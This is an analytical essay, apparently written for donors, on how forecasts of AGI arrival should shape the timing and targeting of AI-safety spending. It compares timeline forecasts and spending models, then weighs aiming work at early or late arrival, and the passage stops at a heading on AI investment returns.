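The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI systems would probably be able to take over AI research in 2027. The latest dates come from the panel of AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), whose median year for AGI was 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Metaculus users' forecasts fall between those of the AI Futures Project and the expert panel.

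| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | A company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, October | One system passes a set of tests of general ability | Median November 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and 75% by October 2036 |
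| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April and May | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Median 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |

Part of the disagreement about timelines is over which event to forecast. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies the Metaculus criteria, the tests include a two-hour conversation in which human judges try to identify the machine. A system could pass these tests and still be worse at accountancy than a good accountant.

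The forecasts also depend on different assumptions. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a donor who thinks a slowdown is likely should expect later dates. The experts' median is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Allowing for the other 20% would move the median to the late 2050s.

Forecasts can also change quickly. Lifland's median date for the AI researcher had been about 2030 until METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The experts answered months before METR's estimate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. But Naam, in *The Most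 Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that records of internal AI use at OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than the aggressive forecasts imply.

A donor needs to know the date after which her spending can no longer affect the outcome. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes this "point of no return" from the arrival of any particular system and from any visible takeover. That point could come before an AI meets the expert panel's definition, or some years after an AI meets the Metaculus definition.

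### Spending evenly until an unknown date

In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Michael Dickens (2026) looks for a rule for spending his own donor-advised fund. He had funded it with a large sum from a job at a technology start-up, which may be most of what he ever gives. He assumes that the money will be useless after the "singularity" (here, AGI). If he knew the date, he would give the same amount every year until then, because early gifts have longer to compound, later gifts benefit from better information, and he didn't know which mattered more.

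Suppose that AGI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in ten. If Dickens were sure of five, he would give 20% of the money each year, and if he were sure of ten, 10%. He puts half the money into each plan. He therefore gives 15% of the starting sum each year for five years and, if AGI hasn't arrived by then, 5% a year for the next five. If AGI arrives at the five-year mark, the remaining quarter of the money is wasted.

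With p(t) for the probability that AGI arrives in year t, the gift in year T is the sum of p(t)/t over every year from T onwards:

x(T) = Σ p(t)/t, for t ≥ T.

Dickens tried two distributions of AGI dates with a median of seven years away, one with a fatter tail of late dates than the other. Both led to spending about 20% in the first year and less each year after that. A known date seven years away would lead to spending only 14% in the first year. Uncertainty raises first-year spending because an early date raises it by more than a late date lowers it. For example, if AGI were equally likely to be three and a half or 14 years away, first-year spending would be 18%.

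If the spread of a forecast stays in proportion to its median, halving the median doubles the first gift. A median four years away, as on Metaculus, would mean a first gift of about 35%, and one 24 years away, like the expert panel's, would mean about 6%. The rule averages the plans, so a donor who gave the two forecasts equal weight would start at about 20%. She can start giving without deciding which forecasters are right.

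The averaging is a compromise that doesn't necessarily produce the best plan. Suppose the good done each year depends on the logarithm of spending (the case in which γ is 1), opportunities stay equally good, and only spending before AGI counts. Under the best plan, the amount spent each year is then proportional to the chance that AGI has not yet arrived, before adding any investment returns. With the two possible dates, that means 13.3% a year followed by 6.7%, which is close to Dickens's answer. The best plan differs much more from his answer when the forecast has a seven-year median and a long tail. A log-normal forecast wide enough to produce his 20% has an average wait of nearly ten years, so the best plan would start at about 10%.

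Dickens also advises recalculating before each gift, which makes the rule spend even faster. In the two-date example, the donor learns nothing in the first four years because AGI could not arrive during that time. But if she reapplies the rule to her remaining money every year, she will have spent about 85% of the original sum by the end of the fifth year, instead of 75%, because each recalculation starts a new even spread over a shorter period. She should update her forecast as news arrives, but the rule needs some repair because it changes her plan even when there is no news.

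### Money, research and influence

An even spread of spending ignores what the money buys. Cook and Corlouer (2022) account for this in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. They model a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. The funder can buy research, which includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI systems, or influence over the development of AGI, through personal connections or government policy. Unspent money earns a return.

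The model follows three stocks: money M, research R and influence I. With r for the return and x for yearly spending on each purpose, money and research change at the rates

M′ = rM − x_R − x_I

R′ = (x_R)^η · R^α − λR.

The exponent η sets how quickly returns diminish. Cook chose 0.3 for research, so doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research. The exponent α makes research cheaper or more expensive as the stock grows, and he set it to zero because he could think of good reasons for either effect. The last term reduces the stock by 3% a year because some results become obsolete.

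Influence follows a similar equation, except that competition also makes it more expensive over time. Cook guessed that influence loses half its value in under three years, and that a dollar will eventually buy only a fiftieth as much influence as it did in 2015.

Research and influence combine into a single measure of preparedness, S. The two can partly replace each other, but a funder with plenty of research and no influence is badly prepared. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance that it goes well is

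Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))).

This is an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at both ends and steepest where the chance of success is 50%. An extra unit of preparedness raises that chance about six and a half times as much at 50% as at 4%. The constants S₀ and l describe how hard the problem is.

Since nobody knows the date, the funder maximises the average of Q over all possible dates, weighted by their probabilities:

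U = ∫ p(t) · Q(t) · e^(−dt) dt.

The discount rate d is 2% a year, mainly to allow for other disasters that would make the work useless.

Finding the best schedule is a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of choosing the best path over time. At every date, the method assigns each stock a value equal to how much U would rise if the funder had slightly more of it. Along the best path, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and a dollar left invested are all worth the same. The path must begin with the stocks the funder has and end with no money left, since money unspent at the end does no good. Cook and Corlouer used a computer to search for paths that meet both conditions, and they warn that the search doesn't always find the best one.

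### The recommended rates

The table gives their average spending rates for 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show how much better the best schedule is than spending 4% of the money every year, half on research and half on influence.

| Difficulty (chance of success if AGI had come in 2022) | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (25%) | about 25% (37.6%) | about 18% (18.4%) | about 15% (11.8%) |
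| Medium (10%) | about 30% (39.3%) | about 12% (14.9%) | about 10% (12.0%) |
| Hard (4%) | about 35% (12.3%) | about 8% (5.9%) | 5% to 6.5% (1.6%) |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were then spending at most 3% a year, which is lower than every rate in the table. For example, Open Philanthropy spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021, which they estimated was at most 2.6% of the money it had available for that purpose.

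The gains are proportional increases in U, which is roughly the chance of success. In the standard case U was about 32%, so a gain of 15% is worth about four percentage points. By their estimates of the value of extra money, that is about as good as having a third more to spend. Better timing would therefore be valuable, but a funder who got it wrong would not lose everything.

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is probably near and slower spending if it is probably far away. This is because a funder facing a hard problem starts on the flat part of the S-shaped curve, where a little more preparedness barely changes the outcome. With decades to go, the funder can let its money grow and later buy enough preparedness to reach the steep part. With a median of 2030, it doesn't have time for that, so it has to spend heavily at once or give up on being prepared for the most likely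 dates. On an easy problem, it starts near the steep part, where steady spending does good immediately.

The size of the budget has a similar effect. With ten times as much money, the funder spends a much larger share at first because it can afford to reach the steep part directly, whereas with a tenth as much it saves. A single percentage may therefore not suit every cause, since a small, neglected problem may need a slower rate of spending than a well-funded one.

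These percentages are less drastic than they look, because Cook and Corlouer assumed that the money would initially grow by 20% a year. At that rate, a fund that spends 12% a year still gets larger. With slower growth, the best schedule spends a smaller percentage each year, but the fund shrinks because spending exceeds growth.

Cook's later check, which treated nearly all the inputs as uncertain, weakens the headline result. The best permanent rate was only 4% to 6% a year. If the funder could change the rate in 2030, the best rates were about 8% before then and 6% afterwards. These rates are still above 3%, but they come from few samples and are far below 35%. A funder who isn't confident about both the date and the difficulty should give these results at least as much weight as the table.

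The model's limitations are good reasons for such caution. It has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". He and Corlouer thought its biggest weakness was how poorly it handles research by people the funder doesn't pay. If outsiders do most of the necessary work, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI. If it could, that would be a reason to buy more influence.

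A second model by Cook and Corlouer suits people and organisations better than the main model does. It divides resources into things that grow, such as skills, staff and trust, and immediately useful work that soon loses its value, such as applying safety methods to current AI systems. If the median AI timeline is 2030, the best plan turns 5% to 10% of capacity into immediate work each year. If the median is 2040 or 2050, it turns at most about 3%. These rates are lower than the main model's partly because the main model counts hiring and training as spending, while this one counts them as growth. An organisation could therefore spend 20% of its money this year, nearly all of it on recruits, and be following both models.

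### A late warning

A funder might get a clear signal that AGI is months away, for instance because a leading company has built it and is holding it back for safety reasons. Cook and Corlouer call this a fire alarm and leave it out of their main results. Adding it raised U by 36% if the funder could spend 10% of its money in a final six months, and by 56% if it could spend 20% over a final year.

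The prospect of a warning slightly raised the best rate of spending beforehand, though one might expect it to favour saving. Cook and Corlouer don't explain this, but their inputs suggest a reason. They assumed that money is a poor substitute for preparation in the final months, when there may be panic and only a few researchers inside the company can do useful work. Doubling research spending in those months yields only about 3.5% more research, while doubling the research done beforehand makes last-minute research 23% more productive.

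The result depends heavily on those guesses. A funder who could use the final months to buy large amounts of computing power for safety research, or to pay for AI systems to do the research, would get much more from a reserve.

### Inputs from 2022

Cook and Corlouer published their results on 24 October 2022, less than a month before FTX went bankrupt. They estimated the wealth available to effective altruism at $32.3 billion, including Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion, and assumed at least $4 billion of it would go to AI risk. Without Bankman-Fried's fortune, that AI risk budget would have been about half as large, and in their model halving the money lowers U from 32% to 22%.

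The 20% growth rate also depended on FTX, because it was based on an increase from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in 2022 that included Bankman-Fried's money. Without that money, the same calculation gives about 7% a year. The lower rate would considerably reduce the recommended spending percentages, although the funder would still be running its money down.

Expected dates have moved in the other direction. In October 2022 the Metaculus median was 2040, with a 25% chance by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2072. The 2030 column, then the aggressive case, now matches the Metaculus median. But 2030 was eight years away when Cook and Corlouer wrote and is four years away now, so even their shortest timeline is twice as long as the one Metaculus users currently expect. The expert panel's median, 24 years away, corresponds to about 2046 in the table, between the two right-hand columns. The table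 is still a rough guide for someone who trusts the panel and adjusts for growth, but someone who trusts Metaculus has to extrapolate beyond it.

### What is a better forecast worth?

The best rate can be anywhere from 5% to 35%, so knowing when AGI will arrive could be valuable. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the same model to estimate how valuable. He compared a short timeline, with a median of 2027, and a medium one, with a median of 2039. A funder that went from near-certainty in the medium timeline to near-certainty in the short one, and changed its spending to match, would gain about 40%. The opposite change would gain it about 20%.

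A funder whose credence in the short timeline changed by less than ten percentage points gained almost nothing by revising its spending schedule. Even a change from 40% to 60% made little difference, because the schedules for mixed forecasts are fairly similar. When the two timelines were given equal credence, the median date for AGI was 2030, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2026 and a 25% chance of AGI after 2041. A schedule designed for that range already hedges against AGI arriving early or late.

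These figures were for a problem of medium difficulty. If the problem was hard, the largest gains went to funders who had been mistakenly confident that AGI was near. They would have spent most of their money while on the flat part of the curve and had little left when it could have made a difference.

A donor who finds both the AI Futures Project and the expert panel somewhat credible therefore gains little from following every new forecast when deciding how fast to spend. A donor who dismisses one of them completely would gain much more from checking whether she is right. Cook added that funders were spending too slowly even for the medium timeline, so in 2022 a small donor could push for faster spending without settling which timeline was correct.

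### If money keeps its value after AGI

An earlier model by Dickens, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gave much lower spending rates than his May 2026 rule. In the model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing how much is needed. If it has funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and the funder's benefit is the logarithm of its remaining money. If it hasn't, everyone dies and there is no benefit.

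If the median date for AGI is 2050, the funder spends nothing while AGI is very unlikely, then about 3% a year in the decades around 2050. If the median is a century away, the funder spends nothing for 50 years and about 1% a year afterwards. If the median is ten years away, the funder spends 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% later if AGI still hasn't come. For the same ten-year median, the 2026 rule would start at about 14% if the spread were proportional to that of his seven-year forecast.

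Most of this difference comes from how the models treat leftover money. In the older model, the funder wants to survive AGI and still be rich afterwards, so each dollar spent on research leaves the funder worse off if AGI would have gone well anyway. That model can also never recommend spending everything, because it takes the logarithm of leftover money, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover money no value, and the funder spent much faster, in some conditions using its whole budget at once. He changed this because he thought it made the question trivial, since a funder whose money can buy only safety research should obviously buy a lot of it.

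Leftover money also has no value in Cook and Corlouer's model, which helps to explain its high spending rates. None of these models can show whether AGI would make money useless, but a funder has to take a view on that before choosing between 5% and 20%.

The 2026 rule leaves out investment returns. Dickens said that including the 5% real return he usually assumes would change the rule little. Over seven years, 5% growth turns a dollar into about $1.41. In the comments, Oscar D suggested that investments in AI might return 50% to 100% a year, and at 50% a dollar becomes about $17. Dickens doubted that anyone could infer such returns from a few good years. Returns that high would matter most on a hard problem, where a large sum spent late might reach the steep part of the curve even if a small sum spent now would not.

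The return on building capacity can have the same effect. When a reader of the earlier essay asked about labour, Dickens ran his model starting with 1% of the workers needed, with capacity growing by 20% a year and a median AGI date of 2050. The resulting plan included no direct research until 2050. He was unsure he had modelled the problem correctly, and a plan that produces no research if AGI comes early is hard to recommend. Still, the result shows how a high enough return can outweigh a substantial risk of being late.

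### One donor among many

All these models describe either a lone donor or a single funder who controls everyone's money. A donor who is one of many does better to follow Trammell's advice and give sooner if the others are spending too slowly, or later if they are spending too quickly. If donors to AI safety should together spend $480 million this year but will spend only $120 million, somebody with $1 million has good reason to give all of it now, whatever share of its money the group as a whole should spend each year.

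How fast a donor should spend also depends on how much others will give later. Peter McCluskey commented on the 2026 rule that he bases his giving largely on the expectation that other people will donate more as they become richer and more aware of how important AI is. If new donors triple the total spent each year by 2029, and γ is 1, a dollar given then will do about a third as much good as a dollar given today, assuming the opportunities are otherwise the same. A donor who waits would have to triple her money in under three years to do as much good as she could by giving today.

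## Should work be aimed at early or late arrival of AGI?

A donor who has decided how much to give this year still has to choose between projects that suit different AGI arrival dates. A detailed plan for using today's safety methods is most useful if AGI comes within a few years, while a new university course in AI safety would achieve very little by then. Work aimed at a less likely date can do more expected good than work aimed at the most likely one, provided it would make a large enough difference if AGI came then.

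Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, defines a strategy's leverage in a scenario as its expected impact if that scenario comes about. The value of aiming at a scenario is its probability multiplied by the leverage there. Suppose AGI has a 25% chance of arriving in three years and a 75% chance of arriving in ten, and that a year of work can help in only one of these cases. If leverage is 2 in the early case and 1 in the late case, aiming at the early case is worth 0.25 × 2, or 0.5, compared with 0.75 for the late case. Aiming at the early case is better only if leverage there is more than three times as high. This threshold falls to 1.5 times if the early case has a 40% chance, and rises to nine times if it has a 10% chance.

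Above the threshold, a small donor should give all her money to work aimed at the early case, because her gifts hardly change the total effort going to it. A whole field should shift effort to the early case only until an extra year of work is worth the same in both cases. If returns are logarithmic and leverage would be four times as high in the early case under an equal split, the field should put about 57% of its effort there.

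### Why early dates get less work

Someone who starts working on AI safety in 2033 can help if AGI arrives in 2036, but will be too late if it arrives in 2029. Only people working before 2029 can help prepare for the earlier date, so it will get less work in total. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that this could justify a focus on early AGI even if it is unlikely.

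His argument depends on diminishing returns. Nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to the nearest factor of ten. Suppose it might take anywhere from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years then adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from 10,000 to 20,000. Each extra researcher-year therefore raises the chance of success 100 times as much at the lower total.

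Cotton-Barratt compared AGI "soon", within 20 years of 2015, with AGI "later", in the 50 years after that. With p for the probability of each case, n for the relevance of today's work to it and r for the total work it will eventually receive, the relative value of extra work on the early case is

p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon).

He asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work. Multiplying these makes extra work on early AGI about 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on late AGI, even though the researchers thought early AGI was less than a quarter as likely.

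This assumes that work today doesn't affect how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that a field's past work drives its growth, so that 1% more work now means 1% more at every later date. Under this assumption, a late deadline doesn't reduce the value of extra work, which depends instead on how much work each case has already received. The median estimate was that late AGI had received three times as much work as early AGI, so an extra year of work was a smaller proportional increase for late AGI. This only partly offset the higher probability of late AGI, and work on the late case was still about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early case. He thought the correct model was somewhere between the two.

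The estimates varied too much to settle whether work should be aimed at early or late AGI. In the first model, combining the lowest answers to each question makes work on early AGI about an eighth as valuable as work on late AGI, while combining the highest makes it more than 150 times as valuable. Forecasts have also changed, and Metaculus users now put most of their probability on AGI arriving before 2035, the end of Cotton-Barratt's early period.

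The argument still applies to nearer dates. If a field grows by 25% a year, it will do nearly nine times as much work in the next ten years as in the next three. On the first model, that alone gives the early case in the opening example almost nine times the leverage of the late case, above the threshold of three. The advantage is smaller if much of the useful work has already been done, or if recruiting today causes much of the later growth.

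### How much can still be changed?

In Cook and Corlouer's spending model, extra preparation does little good when success is very unlikely, so work aimed at a scenario with almost no time to prepare may achieve little, even though that scenario is neglected.

In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney explains why people with different estimates of the overall danger might reasonably aim at different dates. Suppose someone thinks the earliest fifth of possible arrival dates carries a 40% risk of catastrophe and the rest only 5%. The early dates then account for two-thirds of the total risk, so she has good reason to concentrate on them. Another person thinks early AGI would almost certainly end in disaster, while later AGI would give humanity an even chance. She may do better to work on the later dates, where success is still possible.

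An early arrival of AGI is easier to plan for, because the leading companies, their methods and the politicians who oversee them will probably be much the same in two years as they are today. However, a researcher who expects the present US government to ignore advice on AI safety may have more influence after an election.

A movement can also grow over time. Forethought considers it plausible that effective altruism's resources will keep growing at roughly 10% to 25% a year, which would multiply them by two to six from 2027 to 2035. A footnote in the EA Forum version, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, puts past growth in committed money, excluding FTX, at 24%. The top of the range looks optimistic, since a similar calculation from Cook's figures gave only about 7%, which would multiply resources by 1.7 over the same eight years.

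### How good would the future be?

Preventing a catastrophe is worth more if the future that follows is better. MacAskill and Taylor think people have neglected this point when comparing timelines. They consider three dates for the full automation of AI research:

- **2027.** One of today's leading American companies probably gets there first, and AI then improves very quickly. Governments are barely involved, and the safety community has plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it.
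- **2035.** The United States probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance. Governments and businesses have had a decade to get used to AI of roughly today's ability.
- **2045.** The two countries are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is probably slower, and the safety community has had nearly 20 more years to learn and grow.

People can do good by reducing the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. The value of this work is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. People can also do good by improving that future, for example by making it harder for a small group to seize power with AI. The value of this work is the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

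To estimate how good the future would be, MacAskill and Taylor each guessed the chances of avoiding four kinds of failure. The table gives Taylor's figure first and MacAskill's second. Each row assumes that humanity has avoided a takeover and the failures in the rows above.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
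| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good starting values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding serious failures of moral reflection or compromise | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| All four | 21% / 4.4% | 27% / 6.8% | 16% / 4.2% |

The middle date does best on both sets of figures, and Taylor's reasoning about concentrated power helps to explain why. She thinks a coup is most likely if an American project quickly gains an overwhelming lead, and that this danger falls from about 19% in 2027 to 2% or 3% in 2045. Over the same period, the danger from an overwhelming Chinese lead rises from about 5% to 25%. The sum of the two dangers is lowest in 2035.

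On these figures, the future is worth about 30% to 50% more if AI research becomes fully automated in 2035 than in 2027. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case is therefore worth about as much as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. The published gap between 2035 and 2045 is wider, up to 93%, but it is based on a total of 14% for Taylor's 2045 column. Her figures multiply to about 16%, which reduces her gap to about 75%.

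The estimates are very uncertain. Most of the 2035 date's advantage over 2027 comes from the rows about values and reflection, which are the hardest to judge. MacAskill and Taylor say they could have ranked 2027 highest if they had made the estimates on a different day, and they consider the general point more important than the numbers. Even if the numbers are right, a difference of 30% to 50% is small compared with the ninefold difference in total work in the earlier example, so the value of the future will rarely determine by itself whether to aim work at early or late arrival.

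MacAskill and Taylor reach different conclusions for different kinds of work:

| Aim and resource | Date with the most leverage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing takeover risk, by experienced people who can start now | Closer to 2027 | Few others can help in time |
| Reducing takeover risk, with money | Closer to 2035 | Organisations need time to spend large sums well |
| Improving a future without a takeover | 2045, tentatively | Humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover |

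The last recommendation rests on their view that a later date gives people more time to reduce takeover risk. They acknowledge that today's AI systems may be unusually safe because they learn from human writing, which would favour an early date. They are also unsure whether people could improve the future more if AGI came late. People would know more by then, but the safety community would probably have less influence over the leading projects, especially if a government ran them or they were in China.

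These conclusions leave out how likely each date is. If AGI has a 25% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 75% chance of arriving in 2035, even an experienced researcher should aim at 2027 only if she can reduce risk about four to four and a half times as much for a 2027 arrival as for a 2035 one.

### When does the work pay off?

The table sorts common kinds of work by rough estimates of how long they usually take to have an effect. It draws on suggestions by Forethought and Delaney, and on two other essays. Siméon Campos's *AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022) compares strategies for AGI before and after 2030, and Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) defends slower projects.

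| Work | Time to pay off | If AGI is three years away | If AGI is ten or more years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research on current models, and plans that use existing methods | Up to two years | Useful in time | Methods may be obsolete, but the researchers will have more experience |
| Safety policy inside AI companies, and urgent legislation | Up to three years | Useful in time, with few companies to persuade | Rules may last, but other developers may be leading |
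| Short training for people with relevant skills | One or two years | Useful if they find work quickly | Useful for many years |
| Degrees, and outreach to students | Four to ten years | Mostly too late | Very useful |
| New institutions, academic fields and books | Five years or more | Mostly unfinished | Very useful |
| A safety community in China, and support for junior politicians | Ten years or more | Too late | Very useful, especially if China leads |

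It is hard to say whether work on government policy is better suited to early or late AGI. Campos gave a 70% chance that national policy would not have strong benefits if AGI came before 2030, because governments act slowly. Delaney thinks that work on US policy matters for almost any date. They may differ partly because some policy work supports a rule that is nearly ready for a vote, while other work first has to change public opinion.

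A project that takes years can still be worth starting. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving before then. The book's expected value is therefore 80% of what it would be without a deadline, so Ord would choose it over direct work only if it would be at least 1.25 times as good without the deadline. If direct work has three times as much leverage when AI arrives early, the threshold rises to 1.75. Ord thinks that people whose best option takes five to ten years should still choose it about half the time, because the best option is often several times better than the next one.

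The same leverage has a much larger effect on a degree that makes someone only modestly more useful. *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 essay from Coefficient Giving, considers a two-year master's degree starting in January 2027. It assumes that the degree would make the student 40% more useful each year from 2029 to 2036 and make no difference afterwards. Many of the most important decisions about AI may come before or after AGI itself, so the essay also estimates how their importance is spread over time. Its figures, based on the views of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, put 15% before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later.

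By studying, the student misses the first 15% but gains 40% of the next 45%, or 18%, so the degree is slightly better than going straight to work. The essay then gives work before 2029 three times the leverage of work between 2029 and 2036, and work after 2036 a third of the leverage of work in that middle period. This raises the weight on the years before 2029 to 44%, which makes the degree clearly worse.

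The figure of three is adapted from a survey on a slightly different question, but the degree loses at any figure above 1.2. The calculation also assumes that, without the degree, the student would be as useful in her first two years of work as in any later year. New graduates usually take time to become useful, and students may do useful work during their degrees. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* argues that a doctorate is more like a junior research job than a delay in someone's career. Even with threefold leverage, a master's student would break even if she did 60% as much useful work as she would have done in a job.

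### What carries over to other dates?

The examples so far have assumed that work aimed at one date is useless at the other, but direct safety work also builds the field. A researcher who tests today's models for dangerous behaviour produces results that students can build on and gains the experience to supervise them. Her employer learns how to manage such research and may later create jobs for the students. If AGI comes late, these people can move on to other problems even if the original tests no longer work.

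Suppose that work aimed at early AGI keeps half its value if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late AGI keeps only a tenth if AGI comes early. In the opening example, the early case then needs only about 1.7 times the leverage, instead of three times. How well work transfers may matter more than small changes in the forecast. A commenter on Ord's essay expected work for early dates to transfer fairly well, and thought work for late dates tended to transfer less well in practice.

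But some work aimed at early AGI could make a later arrival more dangerous. A reader replying to the LessWrong copy of *Broad timelines* complained that Anthropic and others use the possibility of early AGI to justify building more advanced systems themselves. If, when AGI arrives late, early-focused work does half as much harm as late-focused work does good, the required leverage in the example rises to five.

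Slow research could also help if AGI arrives early, provided AI systems can finish it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that even a very incomplete line of research could help people tell future AI systems what to research. This requires AI systems that people can trust with the work, and someone willing to give them enough computing power. One reader thought that short timelines would still reduce the value of such research by about a factor of ten, because distant theory takes time away from work on the systems companies are building now.

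### When is it a mistake to bet on one date?

One person can reasonably specialise in either early or late arrival. Delaney recommends that people at leading AI companies concentrate on very short timelines and that secondary-school students concentrate on longer ones, even if both groups agree on the forecast. Campos thought that planning for every date was too demanding for most individuals and organisations, but he wanted large funders to hedge.

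Delaney tentatively suggests that the safety community as a whole aim at the 30th percentile, the date by which AGI has a 30% chance of having arrived. This is a reasonable way to lean towards early dates, but not everyone should aim at that date. A field that did so would have few experienced leaders or established institutions if AGI came much later.

Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk may already be betting on early AGI instead of hedging against it. One commenter replied that these people were hedging badly, because they did too little to delay AGI and researched other problems without asking how anyone would solve them in time. Nobody has a good count of how much work is aimed at each arrival date.

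Betting on one date is most dangerous when failure leaves people worse off. Campos argued that funders with short timelines should accept riskier projects, such as an important new organisation whose founders are good but not ideal. A critic replied that such bets usually look good only to people who are far too confident about the date. Suppose a project would do three units of good if AGI came by 2030 and two units of harm if it didn't. It is worth funding if AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by then, but harmful on average if the chance is 30%.

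A failed prediction can also damage a field's reputation. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt worried that people would avoid working on early AGI for fear of looking silly, since a scenario with a 1% chance usually looks impossible in hindsight. He also warned that a field which seemed certain of an early date would find it harder to get attention for late AGI. Ord expects some of this to happen in 2027, because many journalists reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction, although its lead author thinks AI will probably take longer to match the best human experts.

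## Should donors save for the period when AI does the research?

People who expect AGI soon usually assume that they must spend their money before it arrives. Dickens's 2026 donation rule and Cook and Corlouer's model both make this assumption by giving no value to money left over. MacAskill and Tom Davidson, a colleague at Forethought who has written a series of reports on how fast AI might advance, think this is a mistake. They argue that donors should spend most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, not before it.

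Forethought's *Follow our research* dates their conversation, *Should Large Donors Save for the Intelligence Explosion?*, to 30 July 2026. The word "large" matters because Forethought says the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. The conversation was informal and covered unfinished research.

Manifund, an organisation that channels donations to charitable projects, replied the following month in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. It reports that a MacAskill draft suggested a large donor might give away 5% of her current budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30% to 50%. Spread evenly over the three years and five months that then remained, MacAskill's figure comes to about 1.5% of the starting budget a year, and Manifund's to between 9% and 15%. American foundations must pay out at least 5% a year, so a donor who wanted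 to follow MacAskill's figure would have to keep the money in her own name or in a donor-advised fund.

### Why money might do more good later

The argument for saving starts with investment returns. Forethought says a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly make 10 to 100 times her money, and that the market doesn't seem to expect this. If savings grow tenfold but have a 50% chance of being lost or useless by the time AI does the research, spending now is better only if a dollar today does more than five times as much good as a dollar would then. With a hundredfold return and the same risk, it would have to do more than fifty times as much good.

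Money could also become easier to use. A charity that receives $100 million tomorrow can't spend it well this year, because it has to find, train and manage the people who would do the work. If AI systems could fully replace human workers, the charity would no longer need to do this, and a funder could buy as much research as her budget for computing power allowed. Suppose $1 million now pays five researchers for a year. If the money grows tenfold and an AI system does the same work for a tenth of the price, it will buy the equivalent of 500 researcher-years.

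MacAskill and Davidson would direct this labour at fields that ought to advance faster than others, an approach they call differential intellectual development. Their candidates include defences against biological attack, information security, and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI systems). They also mention neglected "armchair" subjects such as population ethics and social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The armchair subjects fit the argument best because they need no laboratories or factories.

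When AI makes thinking cheap, goods and services that consist mostly of thinking will also become cheap, while land, energy and physical tests will become relatively expensive. MacAskill and Davidson expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for anyone who adapts faster than large institutions do. They give the patent system as an example of an institution that would stop making sense. A patent compensates an inventor for the cost of research with about twenty years of monopoly, and if research costs almost nothing, the monopoly mostly keeps prices high. A donor who saw this early could pay for new medicines and give the designs away. She might also fund superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice for ordinary people, which a small elite could otherwise keep to itself.

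Donors hoping for these bargains face two difficulties. First, large foundations are themselves slow institutions, so the donors with the strongest reason to wait may be badly placed to move quickly afterwards. Second, AI labour has to be cheap as well as capable, but during an intelligence explosion AI companies would want all the computing power they could get for their own research, and donors would have to bid against them.

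### Would AI investments really return 10 to 100 times?

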